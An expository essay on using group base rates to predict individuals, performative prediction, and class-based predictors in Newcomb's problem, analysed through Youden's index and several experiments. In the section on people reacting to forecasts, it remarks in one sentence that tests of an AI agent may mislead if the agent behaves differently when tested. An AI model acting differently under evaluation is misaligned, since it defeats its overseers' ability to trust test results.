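Some critics have argued that base rates are useless for individuals, no matter how the classes are defined. Hart, Michie and Cooke made this case in 2007 against the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine classes by score. In the fifth class, 35% of 116 offenders became violent again. Hart and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group but 3% to 91% for an individual, and concluded that the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

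Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show that Hart and colleagues' interval for an individual offender is a mistake. Hart and colleagues took the standard formula for a group's interval and entered a sample size of one while keeping the rate at 35%, but the rate in a sample of one can only be 0% or 100%. The formula is also inaccurate for such small samples. Most importantly, a smaller sample still gives an estimate of the group's rate, only a less precise one.

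Class data with only one outcome per person are not enough to estimate one person's own risk. Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. For two people drawn at random from either population, the probability that both reoffend is 0.36, that exactly one does is 0.48 and that neither does is 0.16. The same holds for larger samples, so such data cannot distinguish the two populations.

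Repeated observations could distinguish the two populations. If researchers observed ten people five times each, those from the second population would do the same thing every time, while most of those from the first would vary. The offender data contained only one outcome per man, so they provide no basis for any interval around an individual's own risk.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents choose A. If each agent had a 60% chance of choosing A, no further feature could improve the forecast. If those 600 were always going to choose A and the other 400 never were, the right feature could raise the accuracy to 100%. The base rate is the same in both cases, so a predictor can't tell from it how much the forecast could improve.

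A group's risk is the average of its members' risks, so it is a reasonable estimate for a member about whom nothing else is known. That estimate may also be a good reason to act. Imrey and Dawid point out that a 50% risk of attempted murder within the next week would lead most people to at least consider protective measures, even though nobody could say whether the attempt would happen.

Hart and colleagues were right that forecasts for individuals are much less certain than forecasts for groups. If a poll puts a candidate at 54%, she may be likely to win, even though any given voter's choice is nearly a coin toss. But the 54% already expresses the uncertainty about that voter, so adding an extra margin of error would count it twice.

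### The broken leg

Sometimes a forecaster knows something about a person that makes the base rate irrelevant. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a man a probability of perhaps 90% of going to the cinema tonight, because he goes nearly every week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. It leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in the records had one, but a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep him from going.

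Suppose a formula forecasts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema. Ten have broken a leg and will stay at home, and 80% of the other 990 will go, so the formula is right about 792 people. A judge who reverses only those ten forecasts is right about 802. Experts can use this example to defend overruling formulas in general, but they also have to recognise when a fact is less decisive than a broken leg.

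But suppose the judge also reverses the formula's prediction for 50 others who seem to be special cases but are typical. Ten of those reversals correct a mistake and 40 create one. The total falls to 772, so the judge does worse than the formula despite having spotted every broken leg. With these numbers, 17 mistaken exceptions would outweigh the ten real ones.

Judges who look for exceptions are likely to find too many, because almost everyone is unusual in some way. Her neighbour's help looks decisive now that we know Lola's grades. A forecaster would have seen many children with a helpful neighbour, an ill parent or a new school, and would have had to guess which of these facts would matter. Charles moved to the basement after data collection had ended, so the move could not have helped a forecaster.

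The comparisons of experts with formulas fit this explanation. Experts usually had more information than the formula, and if they had mostly used it to find real exceptions, they should have beaten the formula more often. Lin and colleagues' participants also did little or no better when they read ten extra facts about each offender. Neither finding is based on a direct count of good and bad exceptions. Experts might also do better if they could overrule the formula only for verified facts with an almost certain effect.

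### When people react to the forecast

Recent data can correct a base rate that became outdated when the population changed, but may not be enough if the forecast itself changes what people do.

The language school had considered offering extra help to students who were likely to drop out. Suppose that 30% of a class would finish without help and 60% would finish with it, and that the school helps any class whose forecast is below 50%. If it forecasts 30%, it provides the help and 60% finish. If it then updates the forecast to 60%, it withdraws the help and the rate falls back to 30%, so no fixed forecast for this class can be right. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention, which makes the prediction one of the causes of the outcome. The school would therefore need to record what it forecast and whom it helped,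 because the students' scores alone no longer explain the results.

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of cases where acting on a prediction changes the outcome, which they called performative prediction. One of their central ideas is performative stability, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes as a fixed point where predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

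Suppose the school instead announces the share *p* of a class it expects to finish, and the announcement influences students so that the share who finish is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If it announces 80%, then 74% finish. If it announces 74% the next year, about 69% finish. If the school keeps announcing the previous year's result, its announcements gradually approach 50%, the only one that would come true exactly.

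A stable forecast can still be a bad one. Under the squared penalty from the previous section, announcing 50% gives an average penalty of 0.25 per student. Announcing 100% gives only 0.10, because 90% of the students then finish, and announcing 0% also gives 0.10, because 90% then drop out. The 50% forecast is accurate about the class, but it has the highest average penalty of any possible announcement. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves much more generally that a predictor can match the outcomes it helps to produce, even within many subgroups, and still have the greatest possible error once people have reacted. Such a match doesn't show that the predictor described people as they already were, since it may have made them harder to predict. Low error doesn't show that a forecast did any good either, since of the two announcements with the lowest penalty,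 one leads most students to finish and the other leads most to drop out.

Reactions can also make a forecast more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites a study of the Black-Scholes-Merton option-pricing model, which "made itself true" because traders changed their behaviour to fit it. The paper also criticises the search for stable points, arguing that people always react to models in use and that institutions should keep responding to them.

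In Newcomb's problem, agents do not see their own forecast, but they know about the predictor and its claimed accuracy. Records of people who chose without knowing this may therefore be a poor guide to people who do know it, just as tests of an AI agent may mislead if it behaves differently when tested. Neal's plan for staging the problem avoids this by recording people who already believe in the predictor. The plan also repeatedly lowers the claimed accuracy, which is in effect a search for a stable point.

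## When a prediction from categories carries information about the choice

A predictor can be right about 85% of people, or even 99%, when an agent's choice gives no evidence about what is in the opaque box. EDT's recommendation depends on how often people who take one box find the million, compared with people who take both. Forecasts based on class can make those two rates differ, and with the usual prizes a very small difference is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

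### How large the difference must be

Call the large prize *M* and the small one *K*. Let *R*₁ be the share of one-boxers whom the predictor forecasts correctly, and *R*₂ the share of two-boxers. One-boxers find the large prize when the forecast was right, so they win *R*₁ × *M* on average. Two-boxers find it when the forecast was wrong and get the small prize in any case, so they win (1 − *R*₂) × *M* + *K*. EDT therefore favours one-boxing when

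*R*₁ × *M* > (1 − *R*₂) × *M* + *K*

Moving the terms in *M* to the left and dividing by *M* gives

*R*₁ + *R*₂ − 1 > *K* / *M*

Statisticians call the left-hand side Youden's index, or *J*, after William Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It equals the share of one-boxers who find the large prize minus the share of two-boxers who do. A predictor that never errs has a *J* of 1. If both groups find the prize equally often, *J* is 0 and the choice carries no information about the box. If two-boxers find it more often, *J* is negative, and under EDT, as under CDT, the agent should take both boxes.

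With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, *J* has to exceed 0.001. If the predictor has the same accuracy *R* for both kinds of chooser, *J* is 2*R* − 1, so *R* has to exceed 50.05%. A smaller ratio of the larger prize to the smaller one requires a better predictor.

| Small prize | Large prize | *J* must exceed | Equal accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
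| $1,000 | $100,000 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 | 55% |
| $1 | $3 | 0.333 | 66.7% |

The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth as much to someone who has a million as to someone who has nothing. For an agent who values the million only 100 times as much as the $1,000, the threshold is 0.01. Neal suggests that some writers use smaller ratios because people are more likely to value sums in proportion to their size when the sums are closer together.

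Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, replaces the boxes with a sealed cheque. An evil genius has already given the agent the cheque and now offers to take £1,000 from them. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would pay and for £1,000 if she didn't. Her predictions have been right about 60% of the time, both for people who paid and for people who kept their money. That makes *J* 0.2, so people who pay hold cheques worth £199,800 more on average, at a cost of £1,000. EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends keeping the money whatever *J* is, because paying doesn't change the cheque.

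### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Neal describes a population of two classes. The larger contains 80% of people, and 5% of them take one box. The smaller contains the other 20%, and 55% of them take one box. Out of 1,000 people, 40 in the larger class and 110 in the smaller one take one box, and the remaining 850 take both.

A predictor that ignores the classes and always forecasts two-boxing is right about all 850 two-boxers and wrong about all 150 one-boxers. It is 85% accurate, but it never puts any money in the opaque box. *R*₁ is 0, *R*₂ is 1 and *J* is 0. EDT recommends taking both boxes, because an agent who takes only the opaque one gets nothing.

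Now suppose the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each class, which is two-boxing for the larger and one-boxing for the smaller.

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecast one-boxing | 110 | 90 |
| Predictor forecast two-boxing | 40 | 760 |

It predicts 870 people correctly, so its accuracy has risen by only two percentage points, to 87%. But it now predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers correctly, which makes *J* 0.627. One-boxers win about $733,000 on average and two-boxers about $107,000.

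Overall accuracy can fall while the forecasts become much more informative. In another of Neal's examples, 40% of the people in a class that makes up 10% of the population take one box, and nobody else does. Out of 1,000 people, 40 are one-boxers and 960 are two-boxers. Forecasting the more common choice in each class means forecasting two-boxing for everyone, which is 96% accurate and has a *J* of 0. If the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small class, it is wrong about 60 two-boxers rather than 40 one-boxers. Accuracy drops to 94%, but *J* rises to about 0.94, because every one-boxer finds the million and only one in 16 two-boxers does.

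So a predictor that wants the highest *J* should forecast one-boxing for any class in which one-boxing is more common than in the population as a whole. Forecasting one-boxing for a class adds its share of all one-boxers to *R*₁ and subtracts its share of all two-boxers from *R*₂, and the first share is larger whenever the class's one-boxing rate is above the population's. In the last example, the population's rate is 4%, so the predictor should forecast one-boxing for a class with a rate of 40%, even though most of its members take both boxes.

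If a predictor's overall accuracy is higher than the share of people who make the more common choice, its *J* must be positive, because a predictor with *J* at zero or below can't be more accurate than one that always forecasts that choice. COMPAS's 89% accuracy for violent rearrests was unimpressive by this comparison.

*R*₁ can also be confused with the share of one-boxing forecasts that come true. In the table above, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 200 people and is right about 110 of them, or 55%, while *R*₁, the share of one-boxers who find the million, is 73%. An agent who is choosing needs *R*₁, because it knows which option it is about to take but not what the predictor forecast. Burgess's percentages for his parole tally are the same kind of figure as the 55%, so *J* can't be calculated from them without knowing how often the tally made each prediction.

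In 1975, the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished a predictor's overall accuracy from its accuracy for each choice. According to Neal, Levi read the statement that the predictor is highly accurate as a claim about overall accuracy, and argued that the problem then has no determinate solution because EDT requires the accuracy for each choice. Neal replies that it is natural to assume high accuracy for both choices, since this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option. That seems fair for a thought experiment, whose author can stipulate anything. Levi's point still matters for a real predictor, because someone has to check which kind of accuracy its record supports.

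Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also think the problem is underspecified. They argue that the two recommendations rest on different assumptions about the probabilistic relation between the choice and the prediction. As Neal describes their view, one reading gives the predictor the same accuracy for each choice, and the other makes the prediction statistically independent of the choice, which would mean a *J* of 0. Neal objects that the second reading removes the problem's defining feature, the predictor's skill.

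His objection looks right, because two-boxers don't have to assume independence. Their argument works just as well with a *J* of 0.9 as with a *J* of 0. A two-boxer can accept that people who take one box usually leave much richer, and can even wish to be one of them, without thinking this is a reason to take one box.

### Making the accuracy equal for both choices

A predictor that forecasts the more common choice in each class will usually predict one kind of chooser more accurately than the other. In Neal's first example, the two accuracies are 73.3% and 89.4%. Statements of Newcomb's problem usually give one accuracy for both kinds of chooser. To be equally accurate for both, the predictor has to randomise some of its forecasts.

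In the example, the predictor needs to improve its accuracy for one-boxers, and the only ones it gets wrong are the 40 in the larger class. It can't tell them apart from the 760 two-boxers in that class, but it can forecast one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the class and, as before, for everyone in the smaller class. About six more one-boxers then find the million, but so do about 106 more two-boxers. Accuracy is now 77.0% for both one-boxers and two-boxers, which Neal shows is the highest equal accuracy the two classes allow.

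Equalising lowers overall accuracy from 87% to 77%, which is less accurate than always forecasting two-boxing, and lowers *J* from 0.627 to 0.540. EDT still recommends one-boxing by a wide margin.

More randomising can lower both accuracies further, which is useful if the predictor has already announced a lower figure. To be right about exactly 70% of each group, it could predict one-boxing for about 23% of the larger class and 87% of the smaller one.

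None of this is necessary for the evidential argument, which depends only on the sum of the two accuracies. It mainly helps by letting participants work out *J* from a single number. But *J* describes a population of choosers, and an agent who knows its own class and the forecasting rule for that class may learn nothing more about the prediction from its choice.

### How different the classes must be

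Neal thinks it is common sense that such a predictor is possible, because groups differ on average in most traits. Philosophy graduate students probably differ from the general population in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they took one box at exactly the same rate.

In principle, a tiny difference between classes is enough. Suppose there are two classes of equal size, and 50.1% of one and 49.9% of the other take one box. Predicting one-boxing for the first class and two-boxing for the second is right 50.1% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. *J* is then 0.002, twice the threshold for one-boxing under EDT with the usual prizes. One-boxers win $501,000 on average, and two-boxers win $500,000.

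A difference this small is hard to establish. The predictor would have to observe about 500,000 people in each class before a gap of 0.2 percentage points was twice its standard error. With a few hundred people in each class, it could easily get the direction of the gap wrong, and *J* would then be negative. So although the threshold is low, agents need good evidence that the predictor is above it, and in practice this requires classes whose rates differ by much more than this.

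Surveys suggest that larger differences exist. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a poll by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% towards two-boxing, so about 44% of those who took a side preferred one box. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65% of participants took one box. If half of a predictor's participants were philosophers, 44% of whom took one box, and half were other people, 65% of whom did, then forecasting two-boxing for philosophers and one-boxing for everyone else would give a *J* of about 0.2.

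The comparison is only illustrative, because the philosophers gave an opinion about a thought experiment, while Shafir and Tversky's participants made choices to earn points. One-boxing rates among non-philosophers also vary so much between studies that the true difference might be far smaller or even reversed.

### Measuring the rates on people who believe the claim

To use its classes, the predictor needs to know how large each class is and how often its members take one box. It can estimate the sizes by sampling people, but the one-boxing rates are harder to get. Neal argues that asking people what they would do in a hypothetical Newcomb problem isn't reliable enough, because their answers will often differ from what they would do with real money.

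The people in the sample must also believe the accuracy that the predictor will later claim. The same person might leave the $1,000 behind if they think the predictor is right 95% of the time, but take both boxes if they think it is right 55% of the time. So Neal's predictor needs a new sample whenever it lowers the accuracy it claims.

People's beliefs about how the prediction works may matter just as much. In a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants chose one box, but some may have supposed that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new studies. Most people took one box in the first and both boxes in the second. The paper attributes the reversal to the second study's better control for beliefs about this kind of backwards causation. The explanation fits the older results too, although those studies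 also differed in their participants and wording. In any case, a predictor that measured its rates with one description of the problem and then used another could forecast the wrong choice for most people.

Neal admits that the search for an accurate claim might fail. People told that the predictor is 70% accurate might behave in a way that allows at most 65% accuracy, people told 65% might allow only 60%, and so on down to 50%. He thinks this is unlikely. People who believe the predictor is less accurate will probably take both boxes more often, but he sees little reason for them to become harder to predict. His example with only 4% one-boxers supports him to some extent. *J* could still reach 0.94 there because all the one-boxers were in one class. Whether real one-boxers would be so concentrated is an empirical question.

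With 20 yes-or-no features, the predictor would have far too many classes to measure each one directly. Neal suggests starting with a statistical model in which features interact only in pairs, which requires 231 parameters instead of about two million. The predictor can use the model to estimate everyone's probability of one-boxing and then sort people by estimate into perhaps ten new classes (below 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on). It then recruits another sample and counts how many people in each new class take one box.

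The second sample lets the predictor correct the model's probabilities. If the people whom the model puts at 10% to 20% actually take one box 35% of the time, the predictor will find this by counting and can use 35% instead. A bad model makes the classes less distinct, which lowers *J*, but it doesn't make the measured rates wrong.

### A fictitious program

Several experiments have presented people with something like Newcomb's problem. *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) describes one that used a fictitious program. The trial came at the end of a session of several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Box A held 20 points. Box B supposedly held 250 points if the program had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise.

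Participants read that 92% of people who chose only Box B had found the points there, compared with 17% of people who chose both boxes. If this had been true, *J* would have been 0.75. With these prizes, EDT recommended taking one box if *J* was above 0.08. The expected winnings were 230 points for one box and 62.5 for both. Of the 40 participants, 26 took one box and 14 took both.

Shafir and Tversky attribute the majority's choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence an outcome without really believing that they can. They found a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move but would have defected if they had known it, whatever it was. But the 65% is equally consistent with evidential reasoning, in which people treat their choice as evidence about what is in the box. The participants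 had two percentages that made one-boxing look much more profitable on average, and most of them chose it.

Neal has several reservations about treating this as a real Newcomb problem. The points were worth around a dollar, so participants may have cared about things other than winning, such as being consistent or finishing quickly. The session took about 40 minutes, which left little time to deliberate. There is also no way to know whether participants still believed, after making up their minds, that the advertised accuracy applied to them.

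The more interesting result for class-based prediction is the rule that Shafir and Tversky found afterwards, which correctly classified 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Its overall accuracy was only about five points higher than that of predicting one-boxing for everyone, but its *J* was 0.41, five times the 0.08 that EDT required with those prizes. A real program with that record would have been accurate enough to give the participants a real Newcomb problem.

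The sample is tiny, however. Even if Shafir and Tversky had not fitted the rule to the same people, correctly predicting 10 of 14 two-boxers would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 45% to 88%. Neal still finds it plausible that they could have reached an accuracy well above 50% by repeatedly adjusting the rule and the claim.

### Predictions from mouse movements

Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, gave people Newcomb’s problem on a computer and recorded their mouse movements while they read the explanation and chose. From these movements, the researchers could predict 73% of the choices before people made them.

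That is an overall accuracy, so its significance depends on how many participants took one box. If half did, *J* was 0.46. If 73% did, always predicting one-boxing would have been just as accurate, without any mouse data.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem also can't use movements the agent makes while deciding, because it fills the box before the agent deliberates. It might be able to use movements made while the problem is being explained, although people may have begun to make up their minds by then. Neal rejects a proposal to base predictions on brain signals that precede awareness of a decision by about 0.4 seconds, because it would leave the agent no time to think between the prediction and the choice.

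Tabatabaeian and colleagues interpret hesitant mouse movements as a sign that people were torn between the two options. If that is right, a predictor can use the movements to infer something about one person's current state of mind, which is closer to observing the individual's reasoning than to looking up a base rate for people of a certain age or education. A predictor could still use such movements to define classes if it had a record of how earlier people with similar movements chose.

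### A supposed AI predictor

The largest and most recent of these experiments is reported in Naito and Shirado (2026), *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, which covers four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic version, Box A held $1, and participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. No AI system actually made a prediction, and participants were not told how accurate the system was supposed to be. A control group was told that a random device had filled Box B.

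| | Took one box, AI predictor | Took one box, random device |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 41% | 26% |
| Second study, no interaction | 45% | 15% |
| Second study, brief interaction first | 42% | 15% |

In the last row, participants exchanged a few messages with a chatbot or watched a random draw before choosing, which made little difference. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the supposed AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70).

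A third study replaced the boxes with three imagined situations, including a job interview and an offer of mobile data. People chose the equivalent of one box in 27% of cases when an AI had made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction. So the effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI, although these choices were hypothetical.

The results strongly support Neal's insistence on measuring rates among people who believe in the predictor. A predictor that took its base rate from the random-device group in the second study would have put the one-boxing rate at about 15%, but more than 40% of the people who thought an AI had predicted them took one box.

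The results offer weaker support for the idea that people follow EDT. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends taking one box only if *J* exceeds one third, so a predictor that is equally accurate for both choices has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one-boxers would win $1.86 on average and two-boxers $2.14, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

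Individual estimates differ from the average, and some participants surely thought the AI was accurate enough. But if participants had chosen by a calculation like this, one-boxers' estimates should have been higher than two-boxers', and they were not clearly higher. Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy is not sufficient for one-boxing. They propose that people must also tend to act as they expect themselves to act, which they call internal coherence.

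An overall estimate doesn't determine *J*, so some one-boxers may have had a more favourable pattern in mind. For example, someone might have thought that only a fifth of people take one box, and that the AI was right about 95% of them and 54% of two-boxers. Its overall accuracy would still be 62%, but *J* would be 0.49. Few people can have reasoned so precisely, and a simpler explanation is that many one-boxers weren't calculating at all. Between 15% and 26% of people gave up a guaranteed dollar even when a random device had filled the box, although no theory of choice recommends doing so in that case, and one-boxers tended to be more willing to take risks.

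Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced participants' earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the fake predictor could have put in Box B. If the box is always full, a one-boxer gets $3 instead of $4, a loss of 25%. If it is always empty, a one-boxer gets nothing instead of $1, a loss of 100%. About 43% of participants in the AI conditions took one box, so the group loses 43% of 25% in the first case and 43% of 100% in the second. With a real predictor whose *J* was above one third, one-boxers would have earned more than two-boxers on average. Under CDT, each one-boxer would still have lost $1 by leaving the other box.

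In the fourth study, 201 participants made the same choice five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. The AI always "predicted" one-boxing for one group, so Box B was always full, and two-boxing for the other, so Box B was always empty. One-boxing stayed about the same in the first group and declined in the second, but 30.6% of the second group still took only Box B in the final round, after finding it empty four times.

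Some players may have hoped to teach the system to expect one-boxing. Neal excludes repeated play from Newcomb's problem because it gives people this kind of reason to take one box, which is unrelated to evidence about what the predictor has already put in the box.

The accuracy of these constant predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes. Within each group, *J* was zero in every round, since the prediction never varied. But an observer who pooled the groups would find a *J* of roughly 0.2 in the final round, as people with a full Box B were more likely to take it alone. That correlation arose because participants had seen the earlier predictions and adjusted their choices. A participant who had noticed that Box B was empty every time would have had no reason to think that taking it alone meant it held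 $3.

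## How an agent's knowledge of itself can remove the correlation

By the final round of Naito and Shirado's fourth study, *J* was zero within each group but positive for the two groups combined. The same is true of Neal's first example, where the predictor predicts that everyone in the larger class will two-box and everyone in the smaller one will one-box.

| | One-boxers | Find the million | Two-boxers | Find the million | *J* |
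|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class | 40 | 0% | 760 | 0% | 0 |
| Smaller class | 110 | 100% | 90 | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone | 150 | 73.3% | 850 | 10.6% | 0.627 |

One-boxers do better overall only because more of them come from the class whose boxes are full. Someone who knows they are in the smaller class and how the predictor treats it can expect $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both. In the larger class, the figures are $0 and $1,000. Both EDT and CDT therefore recommend taking both boxes to anyone with this knowledge.

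Randomising the forecasts doesn't change this. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *p* for everyone in a class, it is right about a one-boxer with probability *p* and about a two-boxer with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so *J* is zero whatever *p* is. The class and the rule screen off the forecast from the choice, just as the driver's class screened off the insurance price from the claim.

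In 1981 the philosopher Ellery Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the person deciding. A *J* of 0.627 describes the random participant, but EDT requires the deciding person's own probabilities, which depend on what that person knows.

### The philosophy student on the quiz show

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) presents Newcomb's problem as a quiz show with an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. The first contestant, a single working parent of three, takes only the opaque box and wins the million. Some philosophy students in the audience scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind. The second contestant, a classmate of theirs, tells the host that the only thing Cassandra asked her was whether she studied philosophy. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and goes home with $1,000.

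Viger and his co-authors favour one-boxing, and Neal suspects that they wrote the scene to mock philosophers who don't. He points out that the student could have worked out that the box was empty, because she knew that Cassandra had only one fact to go on and had learned from her friends' scoffing what philosophy students do. Taking one box would have left her with nothing. She was in much the same position as someone who can see into both boxes, and most supporters of either theory would take both in that case.

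Viger and colleagues' argument for one-boxing assumes a predictor who knows more about the individual. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly. Similarly, they argue, a person's psychology produces both the impression she makes on Cassandra and her later choice, and Cassandra may detect signs of that choice that the person hasn't noticed. They agree that a friend who replaces a sick contestant at the last minute should take both boxes, because Cassandra never interviewed the friend. The philosophy student seems more like the friend than the golfer, since Cassandra learned nothing about how this particular student reasons.

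Neal changes the story so that the student's choice could be evidence. Suppose she has just started her degree after working as a military intelligence officer, and her classmates keep their opinions to themselves, so she doesn't know what philosophy students usually choose. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is evidence of what most of them choose, and therefore of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, she may doubt that her choice is evidence of the forecast, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being good at predicting former intelligence officers.

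### What the agent would have to know

Neal lists five things an agent might know about a class-based predictor: the classes it uses, their sizes, the agent's own class, the base rates, and the rule, which is how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for each class. He assumes for now that the agent knows nothing else relevant except the predictor's overall accuracy, which is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

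| What the agent knows | Is its choice evidence about the forecast? |
|---|---|
| Its own class and the rule | No |
| Its own class and all the base rates | No |
| Everything except its own class | Yes, at the predictor's full accuracy |
| Its own class and the class sizes | Yes, but the accuracy may differ from the advertised one |
| Its own class, with no reason to treat the classes differently | Yes, at the predictor's full accuracy |

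The correlation disappears for an agent that knows the base rates, even if it doesn't know the rule. Its choice could only have been evidence about how often members of its class take one box, which it already knows.

People almost certainly know their own class if the predictor sorts them by age or height, but they may well not know it if the classes depend on brain volume or a gene variant. In the two-class example, a person who doesn't know their class starts with a 20% probability of being in the smaller one. Taking one box raises this to 73.3%, and taking both lowers it to 10.6%. These are also their probabilities of finding the million, so the full *J* of 0.627 applies to them even if they know everything else about the method.

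The correlation doesn't weaken if the agent knows even less. If the forecast would be right with probability 70% under every possible combination of sizes, base rates and rules, that probability is still 70% for an agent that doesn't know which combination is real.

### Knowing the class but not its base rate

Many people would know roughly which class they belong to without knowing how its members choose. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls that when he first heard of the problem, he assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes and that a predictor could be right 90% of the time by always predicting that choice. He later learned that his estimate was wrong.

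Neal calculates what such an agent should believe about a predictor with 70% accuracy and two classes whose sizes the agent knows. For each class separately, the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every one-boxing rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It discards the pairs of rates that would make 70% accuracy impossible. After choosing, it gives more weight to rates that make its choice likely. It then works out which rule the predictor would need for each remaining pair, and averages the results.

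| Share of people in the agent's class | Probability that the forecast was right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 70.4% |
| 80% | 71.7% |
| 60% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 63.1% |
| 5% | 62.0% |

The figures are the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, because a uniform prior favours neither choice. Members of a small class should expect less than the advertised accuracy, since a predictor can do badly with them and still reach 70% overall. For example, if the classes contain 80% and 20% of people, an accuracy of 71.7% for the larger class and 63.1% for the smaller gives a weighted average of 70%.

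For Neal, a real Newcomb problem requires the agent's own estimate to match the advertised accuracy, at least approximately, so a figure of 63.1% counts against this being one. EDT has a much weaker requirement. At 63.1%, *J* is 0.262, and EDT still recommends one box because a one-boxer can expect $631,000 and a two-boxer $370,000. The difference in accuracy may matter when the prizes are closer in size. With Naito and Shirado's prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one box only if *J* is above one third. At 70% accuracy, *J* is 0.4, so EDT would recommend one box to someone who didn't know their class, but two to someone who knew they were in the 20% class.

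The estimate can fall much further if the agent expects the two classes to behave differently. Neal represents these expectations with beta distributions, in which the probability of a one-boxing rate *q* is proportional to *q*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *q*)^(*b*−1), and the average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). In his most extreme case, the prior for the 80% class has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.3, so the average rate is 28% and rates near zero are the most likely. The prior for the 20% class has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, so the average is 40%. A member of the smaller class who takes both boxes should then think the forecast had only a 29% chance of being right.

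This damages the evidential argument less than it seems to, because a member of the same class who takes one box should put the figure at 77%. The agent expects most one-boxers to be in its own class, so it expects the predictor to fill the boxes there whatever the agent itself chooses. *J* is 0.056, the lowest in any of Neal's tables but still 56 times the threshold with the usual prizes. One-boxers can expect about $769,000 and two-boxers about $714,000. Neither prior is very confident, though, and an agent that had seen several hundred members of its class choose would learn almost nothing about the base rate from one more choice, even its own.

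### Facts the predictor doesn't have

People know many things about themselves that no class-based predictor records. Neal's examples include having read Nozick's paper and having developed a headache while deliberating. He models such private knowledge by dividing everyone into two further groups, which the agent knows about and the predictor ignores. The predictor is still 70% accurate, and its own two classes are equal in size. Membership in the private groups is independent of membership in those classes, and the agent has a uniform prior for the one-boxing rate in each of the four combinations of class and group.

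If the private groups are also equal in size, the agent should still expect 70% accuracy. If they contain 60% and 40% of people, members of the larger group should expect 72.5% and members of the smaller one 66.2%. With an 80/20 split, the figures are 73.5% and 56%. An agent's choice is evidence mainly about how people like itself choose, and when those people make up only a fifth of the class, they have little influence on the base rate the predictor uses. Even so, 56% accuracy means a *J* of about 0.12.

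These reductions depend on the agent knowing that its group is the smaller one. Suppose it knows that the split is 60% to 40% but not which group is larger. Belonging to a group is some evidence that the group is the larger one, so the agent should assign a 60% probability to being in the larger group. Averaging 72.5% and 66.2% with those weights gives 70% again.

### When an agent can call itself atypical

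An agent that wants to ignore the predictor's record can claim it is not typical of its class. Neal imagines someone who grew up with fringe religious beliefs and thinks these changed how they reason, and someone who thinks of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes. Either might conclude that a predictor who knows only their class has predicted their choice incorrectly.

The predictor's accuracy limits how many such exceptions there can be. If a predictor is right about 90% of people, a group for which it does no better than a coin toss can contain at most 20% of them, and it can be that large only if the predictor is right about everyone else. If the predictor's accuracy is 99.99%, the group can contain at most one person in 5,000.

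An agent's knowledge that it has an unusual trait can remove the correlation only if the trait is linked to the choice in a way that the predictor's classes miss, and is rare among the people on whom the predictor built its record. A clever argument may fail the second condition. If many participants think of an argument that each considers original, the record already includes people like them, and the advertised accuracy applies to them as much as to anyone.

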